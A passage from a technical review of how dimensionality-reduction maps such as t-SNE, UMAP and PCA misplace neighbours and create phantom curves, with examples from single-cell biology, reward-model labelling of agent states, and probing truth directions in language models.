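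The same argument gives a minimum number of errors. Suppose a state has 30 neighbours, no two of which are neighbours of each other. Each one that the map places outside the circle is an error. At most five can be placed inside without creating a false pair, and each one beyond the fifth adds at least one false pair. The map therefore makes at least 25 errors, however it divides the 30. If it places all 30 inside the circle, it creates at least 75 false pairs, a minimum reached by drawing them as five tight clumps of six.

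### Bounds for typical graphs

Snoeck and colleagues prove that stars and similar obstacles are the rule among graphs in general. For $n$ states, ordinary straight-line distance and $\alpha = 1$, all but a fraction $2^{-n}$ of the possible graphs need a map with at least

$$d \ge \frac{n}{15} - \frac14$$

dimensions. For 2,000 states that means 134 dimensions. With as few as 34 states, no more than one graph in 17 billion fits on a flat map without error. The proof counts possibilities. A map of $n$ states in $d$ dimensions has only $nd$ coordinates to adjust, which limits how many different patterns of near and far pairs it can produce, while the number of graphs, $2^{n(n-1)/2}$, grows much faster.

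A second bound covers maps in any geometry, including curved ones. It uses the doubling dimension, which is the smallest $d$ such that $2^d$ balls of half the size always suffice to cover a ball. The plane has doubling dimension 3, because eight half-size discs can cover a disc and four cannot. For $n \ge 82$ and any $\alpha$ between 0 and 2, almost all graphs need

$$d \ge \frac{\ln n - 2\ln 2}{2\ln(8/\alpha)} .$$

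This geometric result is deep but too weak to constrain maps of ordinary size. With $\alpha = 1$, it rules out the plane only for more than 1,048,576 states, so only the straight-line bound matters for a CLRVis sample of 2,000 states.

Both bounds apply to graphs in which a coin flip decides whether each pair of states are neighbours, so each of 2,000 states has about 1,000 neighbours. Projection methods use far fewer, so Snoeck and colleagues also study graphs in which every state has exactly $k$ neighbours. For most of these graphs, the number of dimensions needed still grows with $n$, but very slowly, roughly as $\ln n/\ln\ln n$. In ordinary space, a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2\ln n$ is enough.

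Here the star gives a stronger result for flat maps than the general formula. In a random graph of 2,000 states with 30 neighbours each, only about six of the 435 pairs among a state's neighbours are neighbours of each other. We can then choose at least 24 of the 30 so that no two are neighbours, which means a flat map makes at least 19 errors around that one state.

One might hope that clusters make the task easier. To test this, Snoeck and colleagues divide the states into $K$ clusters and make two states neighbours with probability $p$ if they share a cluster and $q$ if they do not. With high probability,

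$$d \ge \frac{(1-\xi)\ln n + \xi\ln(K/2c)}{\ln(8/\alpha)}, \qquad \xi = p-q+pq ,$$

where no cluster is more than $c$ times the average size. When all members of a cluster are neighbours ($p = 1$), $\xi$ equals 1 and the number of states drops out of the formula. Only the number of clusters remains, because the map can stack each cluster on a single point.

Stacking no longer works if the map must also leave a gap between neighbours and non-neighbours ($\alpha > 1$), because two states in the same cluster have different neighbours outside it and so need different positions. The bound becomes $\ln n/\ln(8/(\alpha-1))$, however pronounced the clusters are. With $\alpha = 1.5$, it rules out a two-dimensional map of more than 4,096 states.

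### What the bounds leave open

With five clusters of 400 states and $q = 0.1$, each state in this model has about 160 neighbours in other clusters, so the clusters are less separate than the word suggests. If states had neighbours only in their own cluster, and all members of a cluster were neighbours, a map could preserve the graph by placing each cluster at its own point on a single line.

Real states also differ from random graphs because a state's neighbours tend to be neighbours of one another. The states of a robot that drives round a circuit form a loop, which a map can draw as a circle. If only a robot's position on a warehouse floor matters, the floor plan is a perfect map. A flat map may have to misplace neighbours when the states vary in a third way, such as the robot's heading. If the recorded states fill all three dimensions densely, a state can have up to twelve neighbours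 that are not neighbours of one another, but a flat map has room for only five. Whether a map must fail therefore depends on whether the agent's states lie near a simple surface. Snoeck and colleagues leave data of that kind for further work.

Their definition also counts a map as a failure whether it misplaces one pair or a million. They ask, but do not answer, what share of neighbourhoods a map with a fixed number of dimensions could preserve. For now, the only way to find out how much a particular map loses is to measure it.

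### Precision and recall of neighbours

Venna, Peltonen and colleagues (2010), in *Information Retrieval Perspective to Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction for Data Visualization*, treat a map like a search engine. The user picks a state and looks at the points around it to find similar ones. The map can fail by placing a dissimilar state nearby (a false neighbour) or a similar state elsewhere (a missed neighbour).

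Flattening the surface of a globe into a map shows how neighbours get misplaced. If the globe is cut open and folded out, points that look close on the map are close on the globe, but neighbouring points on opposite sides of the cut end up far apart. If the globe is squashed flat instead, all true neighbours stay together, but points from the front and the back land on top of each other.

Let $P_i$ be the set of state $i$'s true neighbours and $Q_i$ the set of its neighbours on the map. Then

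$$\text{precision}(i) = \frac{|P_i\cap Q_i|}{|Q_i|}, \qquad \text{recall}(i) = \frac{|P_i\cap Q_i|}{|P_i|} .$$

Suppose a state has ten true neighbours, the user looks at the ten nearest points on the map, and four states are on both lists. Precision and recall are both 0.4, and they are always equal when the lists have the same length. If the user looks at 20 points and finds six true neighbours, recall rises to 0.6 and precision falls to 0.3. Another common measure, the Jaccard distance, is the share of listed states that are on only one list. The two lists of ten contain 16 different states, so the distance is $1 - 4/16 = 0.75$.

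An older pair of measures also takes into account how serious each error is. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours by their true rank $r(i,j)$, which is 1 for the state most similar to $i$, 2 for the next, and so on. For $n$ states and lists of length $k$,

$$T = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\in Q_i\setminus P_i}\bigl(r(i,j)-k\bigr) .$$

Continuity has the same formula as trustworthiness, but it sums over the missed neighbours and uses their ranks on the map. In their study of experts and novices, Lewis and colleagues described trustworthiness as the share of true neighbours that a map keeps, which is usually called recall.

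The difference matters in the example with four neighbours in common. Suppose six of the ten neighbours are false for each of 1,000 states.

| True rank of the six false neighbours | Precision | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| 11th to 16th | 0.4 | 0.998 |
| 500th to 505th | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| 994th to 999th | 0.4 | 0.40 |

In the first row, the map confuses near neighbours with slightly more distant ones, which rarely matters to someone labelling a region of hundreds of states, but in the second row it mixes in unrelated states. Placing the points at random would give a trustworthiness score of about 0.50, so a score of 0.70 is much worse than it looks.

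For someone labelling regions, false neighbours are usually the more harmful error, because they get the label of a region they do not belong to. Venna and colleagues built a projection method, NeRV, that lets the user choose how much weight to give false neighbours (errors in precision) and missed neighbours (errors in recall). At one setting, for example, an error in precision counts nine times as much as a similar error in recall. With all the weight on recall, NeRV becomes SNE, the forerunner of t-SNE. t-SNE minimises a function of the same form, so it mainly reduces missed neighbours, which are usually less harmful to the labeller.

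As expected, NeRV scored best on all six test datasets by the measures it optimises. It scored best on four of the six by ordinary precision and recall of neighbours.

These measures are usually averaged over the whole map, which can hide poor scores for the states that matter most. If 1,995 states have a precision of 0.5 and five dangerous ones have a precision of zero, the average is still 0.499. A labelling tool should therefore show a score for each state or region rather than a single score for the map.

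### An elephant made of cells

The best-documented dispute about what such losses mean comes from single-cell biology, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells. They commonly reduce the measurements with PCA, link neighbouring cells, and use the links to form clusters and draw a UMAP map. *TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data* (2026) still calls this procedure the de facto standard.

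Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original gene measurements with its 30 nearest neighbours on t-SNE and UMAP maps. The average Jaccard distance was consistently above 0.7, which corresponds to fewer than 14 of the 30 neighbours in common. Some of the loss came from PCA, which preserved neighbours poorly in the larger datasets even when it kept 50 dimensions. The step from the PCA data to the map also lost many neighbours, with a distance above 0.8, or fewer than 10 neighbours in common.

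The map also distorted relations between whole groups. For each cell type, Chari and Pachter ranked the other types by their average distance from it. The correlation between the rankings on the map and those in the original data was 0.4 or less, and some rankings were reversed.

They then looked for small groups of cells that were about equally far apart, and found more than 2.5 million of them in one set of mouse embryo data. The cells were close together in some groups and far apart in others, but the map scattered both kinds in the same way. On the map, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest within a group grew between 4-fold and 200-fold. Some growth is unavoidable, because no more than three points on paper can be equally far apart. But the largest groups had eight cells, and eight points can be drawn with a ratio of 2.25 by placing seven in a regular heptagon and one in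 the middle. Most of the growth therefore came from the methods and from having to fit the other cells on the same map, rather than from any limit on drawing the group itself.

Chari and Pachter also argue that preserving the distances between 10,000 cells to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. That number matches a standard formula for how many dimensions are enough for any dataset, $8\ln n/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the number of cells and $\varepsilon = 0.2$ is the allowed error. Some datasets need a number of that order, but cells that lay on a flat surface would need only two.

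Distortions of this size can change a scientific conclusion. In one test, the researchers used two different programs to merge two sets of pancreas cells. Both programs mixed the cells to a similar degree in the original measurements, but on the UMAP maps, one appeared to have mixed them well and the other to have left the two sets separate.

Chari and Pachter's most famous argument uses Picasso, a program they wrote that fits cells to any outline while trying to preserve the distances between them. They arranged real cells in the shape of an elephant and measured how well the result preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. The elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on the first measure and better on the second. They reasoned that if an elephant is as faithful as the usual maps, the shapes on those maps are arbitrary. They advise biologists to make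 comparisons in the original data and to show the relations between clusters with trees or similar diagrams.

### The reply

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, repeated the elephant test and got the same results. They object to the test's two measures because both concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP were not designed to preserve, while biologists mostly use the maps to find groups of similar cells. They therefore scored the same maps on four other measures.

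| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | Elephant and two-dimensional PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of predicting a cell's type from its ten nearest neighbours on the map | Above 90% | Below 62% |
| Recall of the ten nearest neighbours | Above 15% | Below 5% |
| Silhouette score of the cell types | Higher by more than 0.3 | |
| Agreement between clusters on the map and cell types (0 for chance, 1 for perfect) | Higher by more than 0.25 | |

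The cell types in these datasets came from clustering the same gene measurements, which could favour maps that show clusters. To check this, Lause and colleagues simulated cells whose true types they knew. Only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types, while PCA again scored best on distances.

Like de Bodt and colleagues, they defend the maps as a source of hypotheses to test by other means. They agree with Chari and Pachter that the maps distort distances and that nobody should use map coordinates for further calculations.

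The two sides also agree about individual neighbours more than the tone of the debate suggests. Every method that Lause and colleagues tested had a recall below 40%, so even the best map kept fewer than four of a cell's ten true neighbours. They argue that the false neighbours usually come from nearby and are of the same type, as in the first row of the trustworthiness table.

Results conflict on how well a cell's neighbours on a two-dimensional map predict its label. Chari and Pachter used the 50 nearest neighbours and found that maps were consistently worse than data with more dimensions. Lause and colleagues used ten neighbours and found that t-SNE and UMAP did at least as well as the original gene measurements. The two teams used partly different datasets and labels, so the result may depend on how sharply the categories divide the data.

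The elephant is good evidence that a map's outline and the relative positions of its clusters can be nearly arbitrary, but the reply is good evidence that cluster membership is not. This favours using the maps for labelling, because a labeller relies mostly on membership. However, the 90% figure is for broad cell types that account for much of the variation in the data, and a category such as "dangerous" may depend on a small detail.

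The review by de Bodt and colleagues compared six projection methods on four datasets. t-SNE preserved neighbourhoods best, while PCA and multidimensional scaling, which is designed to reproduce all the distances between points, preserved the overall layout best. On 485,900 paragraphs from an encyclopedia, t-SNE and UMAP produced clusters with recognisable topics such as video games, while PCA produced a blur. But on cells from developing brain tissue, t-SNE and UMAP showed separate clusters and hid the gradual development that other methods displayed. On human genetic data, they can place a child whose parents come from different continents inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two.

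### Marking the points that a map has misplaced

Even if errors are unavoidable, a tool can mark where they are. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă, 2026) presents a software package that does this for any projection method. It replaces each point with an ellipse that shows how much the map has stretched or squeezed the point's surroundings, and in which direction. In one test, UMAP drew two clouds of points at about the same size, although one was ten times as wide as the other. The ellipses revealed the difference, because they were small in the wide cloud and large in the narrow one. When the user moves the mouse over a region, the program also redraws that region closer to its true proportions.

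The package also checks for true neighbours that the map has placed too far apart. It sorts pairs of true neighbours by their original distance and finds those that lie unusually far apart on the map compared with other pairs at the same original distance. It flags a state if many of its neighbours are in such pairs. The user decides how many is enough, and there is no rule for this choice.

The program flagged 425 points on a UMAP map of a mammoth skeleton, which had been scanned as 10,000 points in three dimensions. Many were on the shoulders, because UMAP had flattened the animal and separated its left side from its right. On a map of 2,683 blood cells, the program flagged 72. Some were immune cells whose neighbours lay in three different clusters, like the resting pose in the middle of its star.

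The flags can also help choose settings. On t-SNE maps of 2,000 cells from a small freshwater animal, a perplexity of 80 exaggerated the gaps between common cell types. At 500 the gaps were more realistic, but neighbours near the edge of the map were scattered to opposite sides. Sankaran and colleagues suggest relying on each map only for the parts it represents well.

These flags mark missed neighbours but not false ones, so they would not alert a labeller that an unrelated state has been placed in a region. Each point's precision would show these false neighbours, and a program can compute it without labels by comparing the point's neighbours on the map with those in the original data.

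### Errors before the drawing, and a layout in steps

A map may mix good and bad states because of how it was drawn or because they were already neighbours in the input data. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) separate the two causes in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* They use the user's existing labels to score the links that t-SNE and UMAP compute before drawing the map. A state's precision is the share of its total link strength that goes to states with the same label. If its links have strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the weakest leads to a state with a different label, its precision is 0.8. Its recall is the share of all states with the same label that it links to.

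If precision is low at this stage, a better drawing will not help, and the labeller needs different settings or a different representation. If precision is high but the map still mixes the categories, the problem is in the drawing. In reward learning there are no labels before the first round, but a small random audit would supply enough for a rough check. The check should use only labels given to states that a person has looked at, not labels copied across a region.

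*Cluster and then Embed* (Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne, 2025) describes a program that clusters the states in the original data, maps each cluster separately, and then arranges these maps on the page by moving, rotating or mirroring them without changing their shape. Each map has to fit only the states in its own cluster, so it should distort them less than a single map of all the states would.

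Clusters can still overlap when the map has too little room for them. In a test with ten clusters that were all equally far apart, the program arranged them in a ring with a radius of 4.40. The clusters were 7.32 wide on average, so the ring had room for only $2\pi\times 4.40/7.32 \approx 4$ of them, and they overlapped. The user can set a factor that increases the target distances between clusters, and doubling them removed almost all of the overlap. t-SNE produced a similar picture, but its user cannot tell how much it has widened the gaps.

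The main benefit for a labeller is that states from different clusters no longer mix on the page once the gaps are wide enough. But the whole map now depends on the first step, clustering. If the clustering algorithm puts five dangerous states in a cluster of safe ones, they stay there on the map, and if it splits a gradual change in two, the map shows a gap that does not exist.

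## Curves that principal component analysis draws from trajectories

When the points are successive states of one agent, each state resembles the one before it, and PCA tends to draw such a sequence as a smooth arc or loop, even when the path is random. This makes PCA less safe for trajectories, though it often seems a safer choice than t-SNE because it can reveal outliers and clusters that t-SNE hides and its axes have a fixed meaning.

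### Why a random walk becomes an arc

Each step of a random walk goes in a random direction, regardless of the earlier steps. The forum post *the purposeful drunkard* uses PCA to map several such walks. In 5 dimensions the path looks aimless. In 25 dimensions, 250 points already look suspiciously orderly, and in 500 dimensions the points follow a smooth curve from one side of the map to the other.

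Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* that long random walks in very many dimensions give such curves. With thousands of dimensions, two random steps are nearly at right angles. If each step has length 1, then by Pythagoras' theorem two states 100 steps apart are separated by a distance of about 10, and two states 400 steps apart by about 20. A PCA map depends only on the distances between points, so all these walks produce the same picture, apart from mirror images.

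The path bends because the distance between two points grows more slowly than the time between them. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory's demonstration *Horseshoes in multi-dimensional scaling* creates a similar bend by understating the large distances between points before mapping them.

The exact shape follows from a short calculation. Measured from the start of the walk, the inner product of the states at times $s$ and $t$ is the number of steps they have in common, which is the smaller of $s$ and $t$. Let $u(t)$ be a component's value over time and $\lambda$ its eigenvalue, which is proportional to the variance it holds. Taking differences twice turns the eigenvector equation into

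$$u(t+1)-2u(t)+u(t-1) = -\frac{u(t)}{\lambda} .$$

The curve must therefore bend back towards zero in proportion to its height, as a cosine does. Because PCA subtracts the average, the curve must also be flat at both ends, so only whole numbers of half-waves fit into a walk of $n$ steps:

$$u_k(t)=\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right), \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{1}{2\left(1-\cos(\pi k/n)\right)} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2} .$$

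Since $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots=\pi^2/6$, component $k$ holds a share of $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance. The first component holds 61% and the second 15%, so a two-dimensional map keeps 76% of the variance of a path with no pattern, which is above the common 70% cut-off. Twelve components hold 95%, and about 60 hold 99%.

On the map, the first coordinate moves from one side to the other while the second goes out and comes back, so the path forms a parabola. Other pairs of components produce S-shapes and loops. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the curves matched the formula closely. The result does not depend on the exact distribution of the steps, as long as they spread over many more dimensions than there are steps.

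### Training paths that resemble random walks

Researchers also use PCA to draw the path of a neural network's parameters during training. To compare such paths with random walks, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million parameters, for 150,000 steps. They recorded the parameters at each of the first, middle and last 1,500 steps, and projected them onto 30,000 random directions to make PCA feasible.

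The curves from the middle of training looked almost identical to those of a random walk. The main difference was that the first component held more of the variance, particularly near the end, which suggests that the parameters also drifted steadily in one direction. For a much simpler image classifier, by contrast, the variances resembled those of a random walk with a constant pull towards a central point, and the higher components were mostly noise by the end of training.

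ResNet-50 was certainly learning, since it finished with 71.5% accuracy on its validation images. PCA draws much the same arc for a network that is learning as for a random walk, so a viewer needs other evidence to tell the two apart.

### Phantom oscillations

The problem extends beyond random walks. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) showed that data without oscillations can have oscillating components. This can happen when the data are smooth, meaning that values close together in time or space are similar, or when the same pattern comes earlier in some recordings than in others. In a commentary on Shinn's paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) point out that smoothness is almost universal, so very different datasets can have similar components. In an early example, PCA of natural images produced wave patterns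 regardless of what the pictures showed.

A robot that closes its gripper once per episode illustrates the effect of shifts. The motor current rises and falls in a single bump, $f(t)$, but the bump comes slightly later in some episodes, by a delay $\delta$. For small delays,

$$f(t-\delta) \approx f(t)-\delta f'(t) .$$

After PCA subtracts the average, the episodes differ mainly in what multiple of $f'$, the slope of the bump, each one contains. This slope is positive while the current rises and negative while it falls, so the first component has the shape of a full wave even though the current never oscillated.

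Konstantin (2012) gives a more extreme example in a blog post. The data are 1,000 copies of one random signal of 250 numbers, each shifted by a random amount, with the end wrapped around to the start. The principal components are sine and cosine waves.

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual signs of phantom oscillations: each component has its own frequency, and lower-frequency components explain more of the variance.

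### A labeller names the middle of an arc

Suppose a robot sorts parcels for 1,000 steps, and a network represents each state with 10,000 numbers. The robot does the same job throughout, but the numbers drift like a random walk as the light and the contents of the network's memory change. The labeller maps the states with PCA and colours them by time. The map shows an arc, with the start of the episode on the left, the middle at the bend and the end on the right.

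The arc also appears to contain clusters. A cosine changes slowly near its ends and quickly in between, so the outer quarters of the map's width each hold a third of the states, and the middle half holds the other third. The labeller sees two dense groups joined by a sparse stretch, and reasonably concludes that the robot has two stable ways of working and a transition between them. They label states 333 to 667 "changing over" and rank them below the rest. If the program pairs every lower-ranked state with every higher-ranked one, the ranking yields about 222,000 comparisons, none of which reflects a difference in behaviour. The reward model may then learn to penalise whatever was typical of the middle of the episode.

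Redrawing the map from only the first 600 states would expose this mistake. The arc would look the same, but its middle section would run from state 200 to state 400. State 500, which was at the bend, would move into the dense group at the end, although the state itself had not changed. If the agent's behaviour had really changed at state 333, the change would be at state 333 in both maps.

The curves are most likely to mislead when an episode is short compared with the time the agent takes to return to familiar states. In Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's simulations of a 1,000-step walk, pulling the walk 0.1% of the way back to the centre at each step altered the curves only slightly, while pulling it 10% of the way made them unrecognisable.

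### How closely a component follows a cosine

Protein researchers face the same problem, because a simulated protein also follows a path through many dimensions. They measure the *cosine content* of each component. For component $i$ with values $p_i(t)$ over a run of length $T$, it is

$$c_i = \frac{2}{T}\,\frac{\left(\int_0^T \cos(i\pi t/T)\,p_i(t)\,dt\right)^2}{\int_0^T p_i(t)^2\,dt} ,$$

which is 1 for a perfect cosine and 0 for no resemblance. *Impact of M36I polymorphism on the interaction of HIV-1 protease* uses it to avoid interpreting random drift as meaningful motion. *Decipher the Mechanisms of Protein Conformational Changes Induced by Nucleotide Binding* warns that a map made from components with values near 1 shows false basins, regions where the protein appears to settle. The labeller of the parcel robot made essentially this error. For their own map, the protein researchers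 used only 27 angles that the simulation had sampled well, and in one run the first two components had values of just 0.11 and 0.16.

A high cosine content does not prove that a path is random, because steady movement in a straight line also scores $96/\pi^4\approx 0.99$ on the first component. The share of variance that each component explains helps to distinguish the two cases.

| Path | Share of first component | Share of second component | Cosine content of first component |
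|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk in very many dimensions | 61% | 15% | Near 1 |
| Straight line at constant speed | 100% | 0% | 0.99 |
| Twenty laps of a circle | 50% | 50% | Near 0 |
| 1,000 unrelated states in 10,000 dimensions | About 0.2% | About 0.2% | Near 0 |

Real paths usually mix these cases. A robot that makes steady progress while its other measurements drift would fall between the first two rows, and the figures alone would not show which part of the arc came from the progress.

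### Surrogates with the same smoothness

A more general test is to compare the real path with *surrogates*, artificial paths that share its simpler properties but lack the structure in question. If the surrogates' maps are equally striking, the real path's map is not evidence of that structure.

Whether the test works depends on the choice of surrogate. Shuffling the order of the states does not change the map, because PCA does not use their order. A commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* suggests permuting the data to break their correlations and then comparing the variances of the components. Shuffling each coordinate separately would do this, but it would also destroy the trajectory's smoothness. A random walk would then pass the test easily, even though its apparent structure is due to chance, because its first component holds 61% of the variance before the shuffle and about 0.2% after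 it.

The difference matters for the paths that Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) recorded in *Progressive Cramming*, a study of language models. They searched for a single input vector that makes a model reproduce a text exactly, then lengthened the text by one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, starting each search from the previous solution. The successive vectors formed a path in 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions, and 30 to 100 components held 99% of its variance. A random walk needs only about 60. A suitable surrogate would keep the real step sizes but give every step a random direction. If such random paths needed about as many components as the real ones, the low number would not be evidence of structure.

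For an agent, one could also make a surrogate trajectory by shuffling the real steps and adding them up again. This keeps the start, the end and every individual step, but loses any tendency of one step to continue in the direction of the last. For a robot that turns gradually, the surrogates need to preserve this tendency too.

Neuroscientists often use a method by Elsayed and Cunningham to generate surrogate data that are as random as possible while matching chosen averages and covariances. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* compares its recordings with three kinds of surrogate. The first matches the covariances across time, the second also matches those across neurons, and the third adds those across stimuli. A pattern that stands out from all three needs a more specific explanation than smoothness or similar responses.

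A negative result can simply mean that there were too few measurements. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports a test of rotating patterns of brain activity against 1,000 surrogate datasets. The rotations were significant with all the recorded neurons, but not when researchers reduced the number of neurons to match the number of muscle or movement signals.

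Some recent work on language models uses weaker controls. A model processes text in successive layers, and its representations across those layers also form a path. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) report in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* that the patterns they found vanish when they shuffle the layers or use an untrained model. Shuffling also removes the path's smoothness, so the untrained model is the more informative control, since it still adds each layer's output to a running total. They measured everything in the full space and used projections only for pictures, as did *Representations in Motion* (2026). This avoids distortion by the map, but smooth random paths can produce patterns in the full space too.

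### Repeated episodes and held-out states

Mapping several independent episodes together gives the labeller a strong test of whether they share a real sequence of stages. If they do, they follow similar curves on the joint map, and the first component's share of the total variance stays high. Random walks head in different directions on a joint map, and for twenty long walks from the same starting state, the first component explains only about 4% of the variance. Similar curves on separate PCA maps aren't evidence of shared stages, because twenty random walks mapped separately also produce nearly identical arcs.

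The labeller can also compute the axes from some episodes and project others onto them. Two axes from one random walk in 10,000 dimensions would capture about 0.02% of the variance of another. They will capture more than this even for unrelated episodes, because an agent's states vary more in some directions than in others, and the labeller can use surrogates to estimate how much more. An arc shared between episodes could still come from something irrelevant, such as a clock or a draining battery.

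Holding out whole episodes, and predicting from the map what the agent does in them, is a much better test of whether a named phase exists than holding out states from the same episode. Neighbouring states are similar, so a held-out state can be predicted accurately whether or not the phase exists. Suppose the labeller removes every tenth state of a 1,000-step random walk and predicts it as the midpoint of its two neighbours. The typical error is 0.7 of a step, while the two ends of the walk are about 32 steps apart.

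### Trajectories with real structure

PCA has revealed real patterns in trajectories, and in the best cases researchers also had evidence for them from outside the map. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of the networks behind language models to infer a hidden linear rule from examples. They varied the number of different rules in the training data between runs. A network could memorise its rules or learn ridge regression, a general method that also works for new rules.

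The researchers recorded each network's predictions throughout training and mapped all the runs with a single PCA. They then added the predictions of the two ideal strategies, memorising and ridge regression, as landmarks, without using them to set the axes. With few rules, the networks went straight to memorising, while with many they went to ridge regression and stayed there. With an intermediate number, their paths bent towards ridge regression before turning to memorising.

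Carroll and colleagues knew that PCA can produce such turning points by itself. They trusted this one because the networks' errors on new rules, measured without PCA, fell as the paths approached ridge regression and rose again afterwards, which showed a real change in what the networks had learned.

Real oscillations can also look different from phantom ones. *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex* describes brain activity that travels round a ring, completing a full turn in each sequence, and uses the first two principal components to track its position. A path that repeatedly returns to the same states in the full space is good evidence of a cycle, because a random walk in many dimensions almost never does this.

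A further test is to change the structure and see how the network's predictions change. Kitouni and colleagues trained a network to predict properties of atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. PCA of the network's representations of these numbers showed a helix, which could have been a phantom oscillation because neighbouring numbers have similar properties. But the proton numbers also split into odd and even, which smoothness cannot explain. The network retained most of its accuracy when the researchers set all but the leading components to zero. Stretching the helix shifted the network's predictions by a constant amount, and widening it changed the shape of the predictions.

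The labeller could compare the parcel robot's supposed change of phase with a log of its actions in episodes of different lengths. If the bend always comes halfway through an episode while the actions stay the same, there is no separate phase to label.

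## Projections of a language model's internal states

A language model computes a list of numbers for every token at each layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per list, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens produces about 131 million numbers. Researchers usually treat one list as a state. They project many states onto a map and colour the points by some property of the text. They test these maps by altering the states, as Kitouni and colleagues did with their helix.

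### True and false statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that separates a model's states for true statements from its states for false ones. They wrote sets of simple statements from fixed templates, for example about which country a city is in or which of two numbers is larger. The statements within a set differ mainly in their subject and whether they are true.

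To find out which states to plot, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a text ending with the statement that Toronto is in Canada, and stored the model's states. They then replaced Toronto with Chicago, ran the model again, and swapped in the stored states one at a time. Some swaps made the model more likely to call the false statement true, which showed that its answer depended on those states. Several of those states were at the end of the statement, so they plotted the states for the closing full stop at layer 15.

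On PCA maps of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, true statements separated clearly from false ones when Marks and Tegmark used the models' internal states at the full stop. When they used the last word instead, the leading components sometimes grouped the statements by that word. One cluster, for "China", contained both true and false statements.

The direction that separated true from false statements also varied between sets. The first component of the city statements separated true from false in several other sets, but city statements and their negations separated along roughly perpendicular directions. In LLaMA-2-13B, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, so a labeller who learned from the first set which side was true would have labelled the second set backwards. In LLaMA-2-70B, the two directions were aligned.

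Marks and Tegmark suggest that some of these directions reflect a different property, such as how closely two words are associated. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, but "Beijing is in China" is true and "Beijing is not in China" is false. A model that encodes association strongly would therefore separate true from false statements in both the affirmative and the negated set, but in opposite directions. A map of either set alone would not show whether the separation reflected truth or association.

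### Changing the states along a direction

Marks and Tegmark next tested whether the model uses the direction to judge truth. They subtracted the model's average state on false statements from its average state on true ones, and added the difference to the model's states while it judged a false statement. If the model uses the direction, it should now call the statement true. They computed the direction from one set of statements and tested it on another set, about the meanings of Spanish words.

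Let $D$ be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", and let $D^*$ be its value for false statements after the change. The size of the effect is

$$\frac{D^*-D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}}-D_{\text{false}}} .$$

If $D$ is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the change raises $D$ for the false ones to 0.3, the effect is 0.75. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements as true with the same confidence as it does true ones. The researchers also did the reverse, subtracting the direction from true statements.

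| Source of the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

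Logistic regression, a standard way to fit a boundary between two classes, classified the Spanish statements about as accurately as the difference of averages did. But in LLaMA-2-13B, the direction it found had much less effect on the model's answers. A direction can therefore separate two groups of points well even if the model doesn't rely on it.

The direction in the last row of the table came from texts that make no factual claim and end in either a very likely word or an unlikely one. It detected truth worse than chance on some sets, yet adding it changed many of the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark point out that truth and probability were strongly correlated in the Spanish statements, at 0.95. The intervention confirmed that the direction affects the answer, but did not show whether "true" or "probable" was the right name for it. The negated Spanish statements would make a better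 test, because there the correlation was −0.89.

Researchers also disagree about how much interventions like these can prove. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that changing a chosen part of a model's state can produce an illusion of understanding. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answered that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covered intuitive and desirable explanations.

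### Later tests of the truth direction

One reason to expect a truth direction is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so knowing whether a text has been accurate so far helps a model predict what comes next. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer toy model on data with this property. The model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false.

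In larger models, the truth direction depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe, a simple classifier, at every layer of four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 it got almost all negated statements backwards, rating false ones as true. It worked on both kinds only from the middle layers onwards. For arithmetic, a usable direction appeared in much later layers than for simple facts.

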